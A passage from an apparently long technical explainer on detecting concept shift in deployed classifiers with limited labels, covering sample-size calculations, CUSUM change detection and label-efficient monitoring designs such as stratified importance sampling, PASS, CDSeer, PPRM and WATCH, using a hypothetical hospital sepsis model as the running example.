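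This is true however the inputs or P(Y|X) have changed. The audit does not reveal the risk for each type of patient, but overall accuracy is much easier to estimate because it is an average. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) assumes only that the penalty for one mistake is bounded. According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), label-free monitors can guarantee a false-alarm rate only by assuming something about the model's calibration.

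By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,050 labels are enough to put the estimate within 3 percentage points of the true error rate with 95% confidence. This figure is cautious because the inequality holds for any bounded penalty. If the error rate is near 5.8%, as it was for the sepsis model at launch, most marks are 0 and about 230 labels are enough.

### The cost of a single check

To plan a check, staff need the old rate p₀, the changed rate p₁ they want to detect, and two tolerances. Here the check may give a false alarm 5% of the time and must detect the change 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of labels is

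n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. In Case A, the PPV of the sepsis model falls from 60% to 30%, which raises its overall error rate from 5.8% to 8.8%. The top of the fraction is 0.623 and the bottom is 0.03, so n is about 430. In Case B, risk also rises among unflagged patients, and overall error reaches 11.8%.

| What staff check | Old rate | New rate | Labels by the formula | Labels by an exact test |
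|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error, Case A | 5.8% | 8.8% | 430 | 450 |
| Overall error, Case B | 5.8% | 11.8% | 120 | 130 |
| PPV among flagged patients, either case | 60% | 30% | 16 | 19 |
| Risk among unflagged patients, Case B | 2% | 5.33% | 160 | 190 |

The exact test uses the true probabilities of each count instead of a bell curve. With 19 flagged patients, staff would raise an alarm if seven or fewer had sepsis. This gives a false alarm 3.5% of the time and detects the fall 82% of the time. With 20 patients, the detection rate drops to 77%, because the cut-off has to stay at seven. A cut-off of eight would give too many false alarms.

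Checking flagged patients takes few labels because the whole change in Case A happens among them. They are a tenth of all patients, so a 30-point fall in PPV raises the overall error rate by just 3 points, and detecting that rise takes more than 20 times as many labels.

However, a check on flagged patients provides no information about anyone else. It gives the same result in Case A and Case B, although Case B has 300 more missed cases of sepsis. If risk had risen only among unflagged patients, the check would not detect the increase.

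Monitoring overall error can also miss a change, however many cases are labelled. In the earlier example, offsetting changes left overall error the same while PPV fell from 60% to 51%. About 190 labels from flagged patients would be enough to detect that fall.

Staff who don't know where a change will occur could label 200 randomly chosen patients and check the flagged and unflagged groups separately. The sample would include about 20 flagged and 180 unflagged patients, roughly enough for both of the narrower checks. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm about 10% of the time.

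Reviewing 200 charts is a modest task for a large hospital. Yet Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

#### Tolerances and uncertain baselines

A hospital may not care about a very small rise in errors, so Podkopaev and Ramdas, like Dolin and colleagues, test whether performance has worsened by more than a chosen tolerance. This prevents alarms about trivial changes but requires more labels. If the hospital tolerates a rise of 1 percentage point, the check for Case A has to distinguish 8.8% from 6.8% rather than from 5.8%, and the number of labels needed rises from 430 to about 1,060.

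The formula also treats the old rate as known exactly. If staff have to estimate it from a sample of the same size, they need about 930 labels from each period. With a large, carefully labelled set from launch, they therefore need fewer new labels for each later check.

### Checking continuously

A hospital will want to repeat its check, and each repetition adds a chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the hospital tests a fresh sample every week at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

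Adding new labels to the old ones and testing again causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams of yes-or-no outcomes with a constant rate of 60%. They repeatedly applied an ordinary test, set to give false alarms 10% of the time, as each stream grew to 1,000 outcomes. The share of streams with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, so that each test has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Each week's sample would then need about 1,030 labels instead of 430 to detect Case A through overall error. This is wasteful because each test does not use the evidence from earlier weeks.

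#### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one label to the next. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control. To detect a fall in PPV from 60% to 30%, it works as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. When a flagged patient turns out not to have sepsis, add ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56. This result is more likely after the fall than before it.
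3. When a flagged patient does have sepsis, add ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69.
4. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long run of good results cannot delay a later alarm.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The total tends to go down while PPV is 60%. After PPV falls to 30%, it rises by an average of 0.184 per label. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the new and old outcomes:

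D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes this trade-off as the essence of the problem. Lorden studied it in 1971 by fixing the average number of labels between false alarms, called the average run, and asking how short the expected delay could be. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the answer for long runs:

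shortest expected delay ≈ ln(average run) / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each label supplies D units of evidence on average, and a monitor must collect ln(average run) units before it can raise an alarm. CUSUM achieves the shortest possible delay when the designer knows both rates.

For an average run of 1,000 labels, the formula gives an expected delay of about 38 labels for the fall in PPV and about 960 for the rise in overall error. Both are overestimates, because the formula is accurate only for very long runs. The second is clearly too high, since raising alarms at random, once per 1,000 labels on average, would give an expected delay of 1,000.

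For shorter runs, Hadjiliadis and Poor (2007), in *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model*, use formulas that treat the running total as a continuous process. With h as the threshold, a CUSUM that looks for a change in one direction has

average run = (eʰ − h − 1) / D

expected delay = (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D

| Change | Evidence per label, D | Delay by the long-run formula | Delay by the continuous formulas |
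|---|---|---|---|
| PPV from 60% to 30% | 0.184 | 38 labels | 23 labels |
| Overall error from 5.8% to 8.8% | 0.0072 | 960 labels | 200 labels |

The PPV figure compares well with repeating the 19-label test on successive batches. Repeating the test would also take about 23 labels on average to detect the change if it came exactly at the start of a batch, but it would give a false alarm every 540 labels instead of every 1,000.

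#### Choosing the false-alarm limit

With an average run of 1,000 labels between false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm within 1,000 labels is about 63%. A hospital that labels 20 flagged patients a week takes a little under a year to reach 1,000 labels, so it should expect about one false alarm a year.

A stricter limit on false alarms adds little delay. To keep the chance of any false alarm within 1,000 labels to 5%, the hospital needs an average run of about 20,000 labels before a false alarm. The expected delay in detecting the fall in PPV rises only from about 23 labels to 39, because it depends on the logarithm of the run. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound on delay that grows similarly, with the logarithm of the ratio of the monitoring period to the permitted chance of a false alarm.

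Podkopaev and Ramdas limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. They calculate a lower confidence bound on the model's error rate that remains valid after every new label, and raise an alarm when the bound exceeds the old error rate plus a tolerance. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. They got consistent alarms only when they moved the digits sideways or up and down, because the other distortions did not raise the error rate enough.

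That method averages all the labels since monitoring began, so a long good record can delay detection of a later fall. One way around this is to start a new test at every label and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This makes false alarms possible again, but if each test has a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least 1,000.

#### When the new rate is unknown

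A designer rarely knows how far PPV will fall. A CUSUM built for a fall to 30% would still detect a fall to 45%, but would need roughly 70 labels instead of 23. Wang and Xie describe versions that run several CUSUMs side by side, each for a different change, or that estimate the new rate as labels arrive.

Monitors of more complex data can fall much further short of the theoretical limit. Itkin studied how quickly a monitor could detect that a language model had begun to make things up. With an average run of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. Itkin attributes most of the gap to scores that used less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. An audit of right and wrong decisions should come much closer to its limit, because it depends on only two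 rates.

Hospital patients also differ in risk. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM that accounts for each patient's expected risk, so that a run of very ill patients does not look like a fall in the quality of care. A sepsis model's scores could provide those expected risks if the model was calibrated at launch.

### Why small changes need so many labels

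The number of labels needed to detect a change of size e is proportional to 1/e². For example, a rise in overall error from 5.8% to 7.3% is half as large as the one in Case A and takes about 1,620 labels to detect, nearly four times as many.

Better statistics cannot remove this need for labelled cases, and the proof again compares two situations. Suppose the error rate is 5.8% in one and 8.8% in the other, and a monitor receives n marks from one of them. For it to raise an alarm 5% of the time in the first situation and 80% of the time in the second, the total variation distance between the two distributions of results must be at least 0.75. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(nD/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second situation from the first for a single mark. Here D = 0.0072, so n must be at least 157. For a small change e from an error rate p, D is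 approximately e²/(2p(1−p)), so the minimum n is roughly proportional to 1/e².

No test can reach the minimum of 157 labels. When staff record only whether each decision was right, the best possible test is a cut-off on the number of errors, the test that needed about 450 labels.

Han and colleagues applied the same kind of argument to the prediction sets described earlier. In their two situations, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the input increases, the chance of a particular label falls slightly in one situation and rises slightly in the other. A designer needs on the order of 1/ε² new labels to set the threshold for listing that label to within ε. With too few, any method fails at least a quarter of the time in one of the situations, even with all the old labelled data and an unlimited supply of new inputs.

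### Covering many classes or groups

A hospital needs still more labelled cases if it wants to check every ward or diagnosis separately. Suppose it checks the PPV of the sepsis model on 20 wards. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.25% per ward. By the formula, this takes about 35 flagged patients per ward, or 700 in all, compared with 16 for a single check of the whole hospital.

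In July 2026, Han and colleagues proved that setting thresholds for K classes, all accurate to within ε at once, takes on the order of K log K / ε² labels. The factor K arises because each class needs its own labels, and the factor log K because all K thresholds have to be accurate at the same time, which requires more certainty about each one. This minimum applies to plans that fix the number of labels per class in advance, so a plan that adapts as results arrive might need fewer.

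Tests on real data suggest that setting thresholds from a few new labels per class can be worse than using no new labels. The tests applied a model that recognises 60 kinds of human action to people it had not seen in training. With thresholds from the old data, the model's prediction sets included the true label 79% of the time in the weakest tenth of classes. Thresholds based on 19 new labels per class reduced this to 76%. The new labels did better than the old data only from about 42 per class, or about 2,500 in all.

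Rare classes also increase the number of labels needed. Staff know a patient's ward and score before they know the outcome, so they can sample by either. They can't sample by sepsis status, because the audit is meant to find out who has sepsis. Only 7.8% of patients had sepsis at launch, so a random sample would need about 640 labels to find 50 of them.

Han and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation with 345 classes, each of which needed at least 91 labels for a useful threshold. If the classes were equally common, 31,395 labels would provide 91 per class on average. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, that many labels left 59% of the classes without a useful threshold.

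### What these figures assume

These sample sizes assume that staff choose cases at random and obtain a label for every one. Missing labels can reverse the result. Suppose reviewers in Case A leave out half of the cases that the model got wrong, because the records are unclear, but label all the others. The measured error rate would be 4.6%, so the model would seem to have improved since launch. Staff should calculate how much the unlabelled cases could change the result.

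The figures also depend on every sampled case coming from after the change. If half of the 430 cases predate it, the expected error rate is 7.3%, and the chance of detecting the change drops from about 80% to less than 40%. The figures do not include the time spent waiting for outcomes.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they assign the wrong label to 5% of patients, regardless of whether the model was right. They then make some correct decisions look wrong and some wrong ones look correct:

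measured error = 0.95 × true error + 0.05 × (1 − true error)

The measured rate is 10.2% at launch and 12.9% in Case A. The difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.7, and chance variation increases because both rates are higher. The check now needs about 840 labels instead of 430.

The check on unflagged patients needs about 490 labels instead of 160, because sepsis is so rare among them that most of those whom reviewers label as having it at launch do not have it. The check on flagged patients needs 20 labels instead of 16.

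Staff should also label the old and new cases in the same way. If the 5.8% at launch came from perfect labels and the audit's reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, an unchanged model will appear to have an error rate of 10.2%. A check of 430 cases would then give a false alarm about 95% of the time. Staff can avoid this by having the same reviewers label a random sample of launch cases mixed in with the recent ones.

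Simple random sampling is the easiest design to analyse, but it often needs more labels than other designs. Methods such as the one in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) can reduce the number by selecting some kinds of case more often than others.

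## Choosing which cases to label

Uncertainty sampling requests true outcomes only for the cases where a model's confidence is lowest. It can work well for training, but it is a poor way to look for concept shift. Low confidence shows where the old relationship between inputs and outcomes was unclear, and that relationship may since have changed in cases the model scores with high confidence.

In the sepsis example, the model's confidence is 60% for each of the 1,000 flagged patients and 98% for each of the other 9,000. If staff labeled the 200 cases with the lowest confidence, all would be flagged patients. In Case B, staff would see PPV fall from 60% to 30% but would not find the 300 extra missed cases of sepsis. If risk had risen only among unflagged patients, staff would see no change.

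Accuracy can also fall further where a model is confident. A change can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points in a group where a yes-or-no model is correct on half the cases, but by as much as 98 points where it is correct on 98% of them. Confident cases can take more labels to check, too. By the exact tests in the previous section, staff need 19 flagged patients to detect the fall in PPV and about 190 unflagged patients to detect the rise in risk. About nine labels in ten should therefore go to the unflagged patients, about whom the model is most confident.

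*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested ECHO, a drift detector that requests labels for low-confidence cases. In an artificial dataset called Sine, the first of two changes reversed every label while the inputs stayed stable. ECHO requested labels for only 0.03% of the cases, about five, because few had low confidence. On average it detected one of the two changes. On two other datasets it requested every label, so the labelling workload was also hard to predict.

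A design can still favour some cases over others, but every case the model might get wrong needs some chance of selection, and staff need to know what that chance is.

### Stratified importance sampling

If staff in Case B label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged patients, chosen at random within each group, they can expect about 70 wrong decisions in the first group and 5 in the second. Counting all 200 patients equally gives an error rate of 38%, which is far too high because half the sample is flagged, compared with only 10% of all patients. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all patients gives 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 5.33% = 11.8%, the true rate.

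Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual cases. If a case is three times as likely to be chosen as it would be under simple random sampling, an error on it counts a third as much. Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection, so the estimate omits errors on them.

Lupo Marsigli and Angel Lopez de Haro of Amazon combine sampling weights with groups of cases in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. Their method needs a batch of recent cases, the model's scores and a fixed number of labels.

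1. Divide the batch into groups, called strata, using the inputs or scores.
2. Give each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the cases.
3. Within each stratum, choose cases at random, but give a higher chance to those whose scores suggest an error.
4. Obtain the true labels and weight each error to correct for the case's chance of selection.
5. Average the weighted errors in each stratum, then combine the averages according to the size of the strata.

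Scores that predict errors poorly make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. With 100 labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the mean squared error was about one-ninth that of simple random sampling, which would need about 900 labels to match it. With 500 labels on a credit-default dataset, the error was smaller by a factor of only 1.4. On a smaller set of digits, importance sampling without strata reduced the error by a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.2 for the combined method.

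These savings depend on errors occurring where the scores suggest they will, and a concept shift can change where they occur. Dividing labels between strata limits the effect of such a change. Without step 2, a design might give 190 of 200 labels to flagged patients and ten to the rest. Those ten would include at least one missed case of sepsis 18% of the time at launch and 42% of the time in Case B, so staff would struggle to tell the two situations apart. Each missed case found would add 9 percentage points to the estimated error rate. If flagged and unflagged patients are separate strata, 180 of the labels go to unflagged patients.

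The published procedure rounds down the number of labels for each stratum. With a budget of 200, a stratum containing 0.4% of patients would get none, so its patients could never be selected. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro merged very small strata with their neighbours in their experiments, and a hospital should do the same.

### Dividing labels between suspected and neglected regions

A concept shift may affect only some kinds of case, such as the output of one faulty machine in a factory. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, describe a method called PASS for finding such changes in models that predict a number. At each step, PASS has a fixed number of labels, which it divides between two searches:

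- **Suspected regions.** PASS picks an earlier labelled case with a probability proportional to the square of the model's error on it, then samples a new point nearby. A case with an error of 10 is therefore 100 times as likely to be picked as one with an error of 1. The search radius can shrink over time.
- **Neglected regions.** PASS divides the range of possible inputs into cells and records when it last sampled each one. It picks a cell at random and accepts it with a probability that grows with the time since the last visit. With 100 cells and at least 100 steps completed, it accepts a cell last sampled 20 steps ago 20% of the time, and one left for 100 steps every time.

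PASS then updates two running averages that give more weight to recent results, one tracking the largest errors and the other tracking how widely the errors vary. PASS raises an alarm when either average passes its limit. Pyeon and colleagues report that PASS detected local changes more accurately and with fewer labels than other methods, both in simulations and on UK electricity prices.

They suggest that the method also extends to classification, but large errors in classification may reflect only ordinary uncertainty. In the sepsis example, flagged patients are 10% of all patients at launch but account for 58% of the total squared difference between scores and outcomes. They would therefore receive about 58% of the labels for suspected regions even if nothing had changed. The search of neglected regions protects against this bias, but it leaves few labels for each cell when a model has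 many inputs. Splitting each of 20 inputs into two ranges creates more than a million cells.

PASS also samples new points at chosen input values. A factory engineer may be able to run a machine at those values, but a hospital would have to find the real patient who most closely matches them.

### One label from each cluster

Pham and colleagues, some of whom work at the telecoms company Ericsson, wanted a method that would let experts label several cases in one sitting. Their detector, CDSeer, works with any type of model.

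1. Group the latest cases, 1,000 by default, into clusters with similar inputs.
2. Ask an expert to label one case from each cluster.
3. Keep the newest true labels, 15 by default, and spread them to similar unlabelled cases.
4. Train a second model, the "inspector", on the result.
5. Raise an alarm when the inspector and the deployed model start to disagree more often.

Label-free disagreement methods cannot detect concept shift with stable inputs, but CDSeer can because its inspector learns from recent outcomes. In a test on a month of data from network routers, where equipment upgrades had caused two such shifts, CDSeer found both with labels for 0.6% of the cases, or about 280, and 71% of its alarms were correct. ECHO also found both, but with labels for 48% of the cases, and only 14% of its alarms were correct. On the Sine dataset, CDSeer found 80% of the changes, but about half of its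 alarms were false. CDSeer has no proven limit on its false-alarm rate.

Step 3 relies on similar cases having the same label. This works for Sine, where a formula determines every label from the inputs, but less well for sepsis. In Case B, about 95% of unflagged patients still don't develop sepsis. Most of the labels that CDSeer spread among them would be "no sepsis", as before, so the inspector's predictions would be unlikely to differ much from the deployed model's.

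Experts can also swap a selected case for another in the same cluster that is easier to label. This saves time, but nobody then knows each case's chance of selection. If the deployed model also does better on cases that are easy to label, its error rate will look too low in the labelled sample.

### Requesting labels on demand

An organisation may prefer to pay for labels only when something seems wrong. *Request-and-Reverify* describes a two-stage method for this. The first stage is a monitor that needs no labels. One version tracks the model's average uncertainty, and another tests each input separately. If the monitor raises an alarm, staff label cases from before and after the suspected change. In the uncertainty version, the second stage trains a classifier on the cases from one period and tests it on the other, then does the reverse. It confirms the change if the errors are much larger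 than when the cases are shuffled between periods.

The uncertainty version used labels for 13% to 35% of cases on seven of eight artificial datasets. In the eighth, 4CR, P(Y|X) changed but P(X) did not. Neither version used any labels or detected any changes there, although three detectors with access to every label did well. The second stage can cancel a false alarm, but it cannot find a change that the first stage missed.

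*MLDemon* (2021) presents a safer way to combine a label-free monitor with labels on demand. Given a stream of unlabelled cases and a label budget, the system uses the monitor's readings to help decide when the next check is due. It does not rely on those readings completely, because a monitor that never raised an alarm could otherwise postpone the checks forever. Request-and-reverify lacks this safeguard because it requests labels only if its first stage raises an alarm. Between checks, an estimate of accuracy is reliable only if accuracy changes gradually.

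Gradual change helps because it limits how quickly a check goes out of date. If a model's error rate cannot move by more than 1 percentage point per 1,000 patients, the error rate measured in a check stays within 3 points of the true rate for the next 3,000 patients, apart from sampling error.

On-demand labelling saves labels when the monitor's readings indicate that a check can wait. Under concept shift with stable inputs, those readings don't trigger an early check, so MLDemon would probably find the change only at its next routine check. A sudden change, such as a laboratory's switch to a new formula, also breaks the assumption of gradual change, so the estimate could be badly wrong until that check.

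### Letting another model label the rest

Staff can often get more from a small random sample if a helper model labels the cases for which they have no true outcomes. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, called PPRM, uses the true labels to correct the helper's bias. For right-or-wrong decisions, its estimate of the error rate at each step is

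estimate = ηH + (E − ηh)

- H is the share of unlabelled cases on which the helper's label contradicts the deployed model.
- E is the share of truly labelled cases on which the true label contradicts the deployed model.
- h is the share of those same truly labelled cases on which the helper's label contradicts the deployed model.
- η is how heavily the estimate relies on the helper. If η is 0, the estimate is that of an ordinary audit.

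The estimate is unbiased even if the helper is often wrong. The labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so H and h have the same expected value. On average, ηH and ηh cancel, leaving E, whose expected value is the true error rate. This requires staff to choose the labelled cases at random and to set η using only earlier data.

For example, suppose staff audit 200 random patients in Case A, where the true error rate is 8.8%. Their helper calls every patient healthy, so it disagrees with the model on every flagged patient, and H is 10%. By chance, the audit includes 26 flagged patients instead of the expected 20, so h is 13%. The model is wrong more often about flagged patients, so an ordinary audit with 26 of them would show an error rate of 10.8% on average. The difference between h and H is used to correct for the extra flagged patients. With η at 0.68, the best value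 here, the estimate is 6.8% + 10.8% − 8.8% = 8.8%.

#### When the helper is out of date

In the paper's variance formula, the number of labels a helper can save depends on r, the correlation between the model's true errors and the errors the helper marks. With many unlabelled cases and the best η, an audit that uses the helper needs 1 − r² times as many labels as an ordinary audit of the same precision. In the example, r² is 0.52, so even this crude helper roughly halves the labels needed. Stratifying patients by whether the model flagged them would save as many labels.

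Suppose instead that the helper learned from the same old records as the deployed model and never disagrees with it. Then H and h are both zero, so the estimate is E. The estimate is still unbiased, but the helper doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

A helper that is only partly out of date still reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose 10% of a language model's answers contain ordinary mistakes, which a judge model always spots. Another 10% are outdated, and the judge accepts them because its knowledge is equally old. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, r², is then 0.44, so staff need 56% as many labels as in an ordinary audit. If all the mistakes were outdated answers, the judge would not reduce the number of labels at all.

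If a fixed helper uses only the deployed model's inputs and those inputs are stable, a concept shift cannot change H. All evidence of the shift then comes from the true labels, and the helper only reduces random variation.

A poor helper can delay an alarm. The correction can push individual estimates below 0 or above 1, and the alarm rule has to account for this wider range. PPRM reduces its reliance on a poor helper by choosing η from the previous 60 steps, but soon after a sudden change, most of those steps are from before the change.

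#### What the experiments found

The researchers gave PPRM one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and compared it with a monitor that used only the true labels. They set both methods to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 25%.

One test used images with gradually increasing noise and a larger image classifier as the helper. The true error rate passed the safe limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only monitor did so at about step 800.

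In another test, a small language model answered exam and general-knowledge questions, which became harder from step 200, and other language models acted as judges. The true error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the labels-only monitor raised an alarm at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, PPRM raised an alarm at step 450 on average, which cut the delay by about a third. With the smallest judge, PPRM raised it at step 509. With η fixed at 1 for that judge, the alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with labels alone.

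In both tests the inputs changed, but the correct answer to any given question or image did not. The results therefore show how much a helper saves while its knowledge is still valid, but not how PPRM performs after a concept shift makes the helper out of date.

#### Monitoring with no true labels

The researchers also tried a method by Schirmer and colleagues that uses no true labels after deployment, and it never raised an alarm in the image test. Such methods use signals such as the model's uncertainty in place of true errors, so they need the calibration assumption from the previous section. PPRM receives some true labels, so it doesn't need that assumption.

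Even if the assumption holds, a label-free method can miss a concept shift. Suppose its uncertain cases are the 10% of patients whom the sepsis model flagged. At launch, the model was right about 60% of them, or 6% of all patients. The method subtracts this 6% from the 10% to get a lower limit of 4% on the error rate. In Case A, the true error rate rises from 5.8% to 8.8%, but the lower limit stays at 4%. The method's guarantee covers only false alarms, so the guarantee can hold even when the method misses a serious failure.

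### Telling concept shift from input shift

A model's errors can rise because P(Y|X) has changed or because the model now receives harder cases. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these causes by running two conformal test martingales side by side. As described earlier, each tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the data have changed.

The first test uses only the inputs. The second uses true labels as well, and measures how unusual the gap is between each prediction and its outcome. If the first test responds, WATCH applies importance weighting to the old cases in the second, so that it does not raise an alarm about a harmless change in the mix of cases. The results can combine in three ways:

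- If only the input test responds, the inputs have changed but the weights have corrected for it.
- If only the labelled test responds, the likely cause is concept shift.
- If both respond, WATCH diagnoses an input shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

A simulated sepsis model that uses only a patient's age illustrates the second result. A new strain of microbe makes sepsis more likely in children, but the distribution of patients' ages does not change. The labelled test raises an alarm and the input test does not.

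The third diagnosis is less certain because the labelled test assumes both that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that the weights are correct, and an alarm could mean that either is false. If a hospital starts treating older patients just as it introduces a new treatment, WATCH could attribute the alarm to the patients' ages alone.

If the gambler starts with $1 and an alarm sounds at $100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. With that limit, WATCH's labelled test needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect concept shifts in three datasets. A method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often prediction intervals miss the true outcome needed 537, 603 and 803. The advantage was smaller when the average run between false alarms was fixed at 20,000 cases instead, with WATCH clearly faster on one dataset, slightly faster on another and no faster on the third.

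WATCH needs a true label for every case it tests, so it does not reduce the number of labels by selecting cases. It uses the size of each error to get more evidence from each label. A hospital could run it on a random audit sample. If staff chose cases by uncertainty instead, their selection might set off the input test even if the patients had not changed.

The first four versions of the paper omitted a condition from its main theorem. The condition is roughly that each new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The fifth version adds the condition and gives a counterexample to the earlier claim. Prinster and colleagues explain that the test described here already met the condition, so the correction does not affect their experiments.

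### Comparing the designs

| Design | Labels needed | Main assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.03% to 100% of cases in tests of ECHO | Errors occur where the model is unsure | Shift where the model is confident |
| Stratified importance sampling | A fixed number per batch | Every case has a known, non-zero chance of selection | Shifts that leave the overall error rate unchanged |
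| PASS | A fixed number per step | Large past errors are a guide to where to look | Shift in a small region it has not sampled recently |
| CDSeer | 0.6% to 1% of cases in tests | Similar cases have the same label | Changes in risk that leave the most common label unchanged |
| Request-and-reverify | None until the inputs seem to change | Concept shift also changes the inputs | Concept shift with stable inputs |
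| MLDemon | A limited budget, used on demand | Accuracy changes gradually | Sudden shift between checks |
| PPRM | One for every 15 unlabelled cases in tests | Labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population | Shifts that leave the overall error rate unchanged |
| WATCH | Every case tested | Weights can correct for mild input shifts | Shifts that leave its measure of unusualness unchanged |

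A hospital can combine designs. It could start with the previous section's audit of about 200 random patients, both flagged and unflagged, and then use any remaining labels on wards or diagnoses where staff suspect a problem. Staff should keep the two sets separate when they calculate the overall error rate, because the second set will contain more errors than a random sample would.
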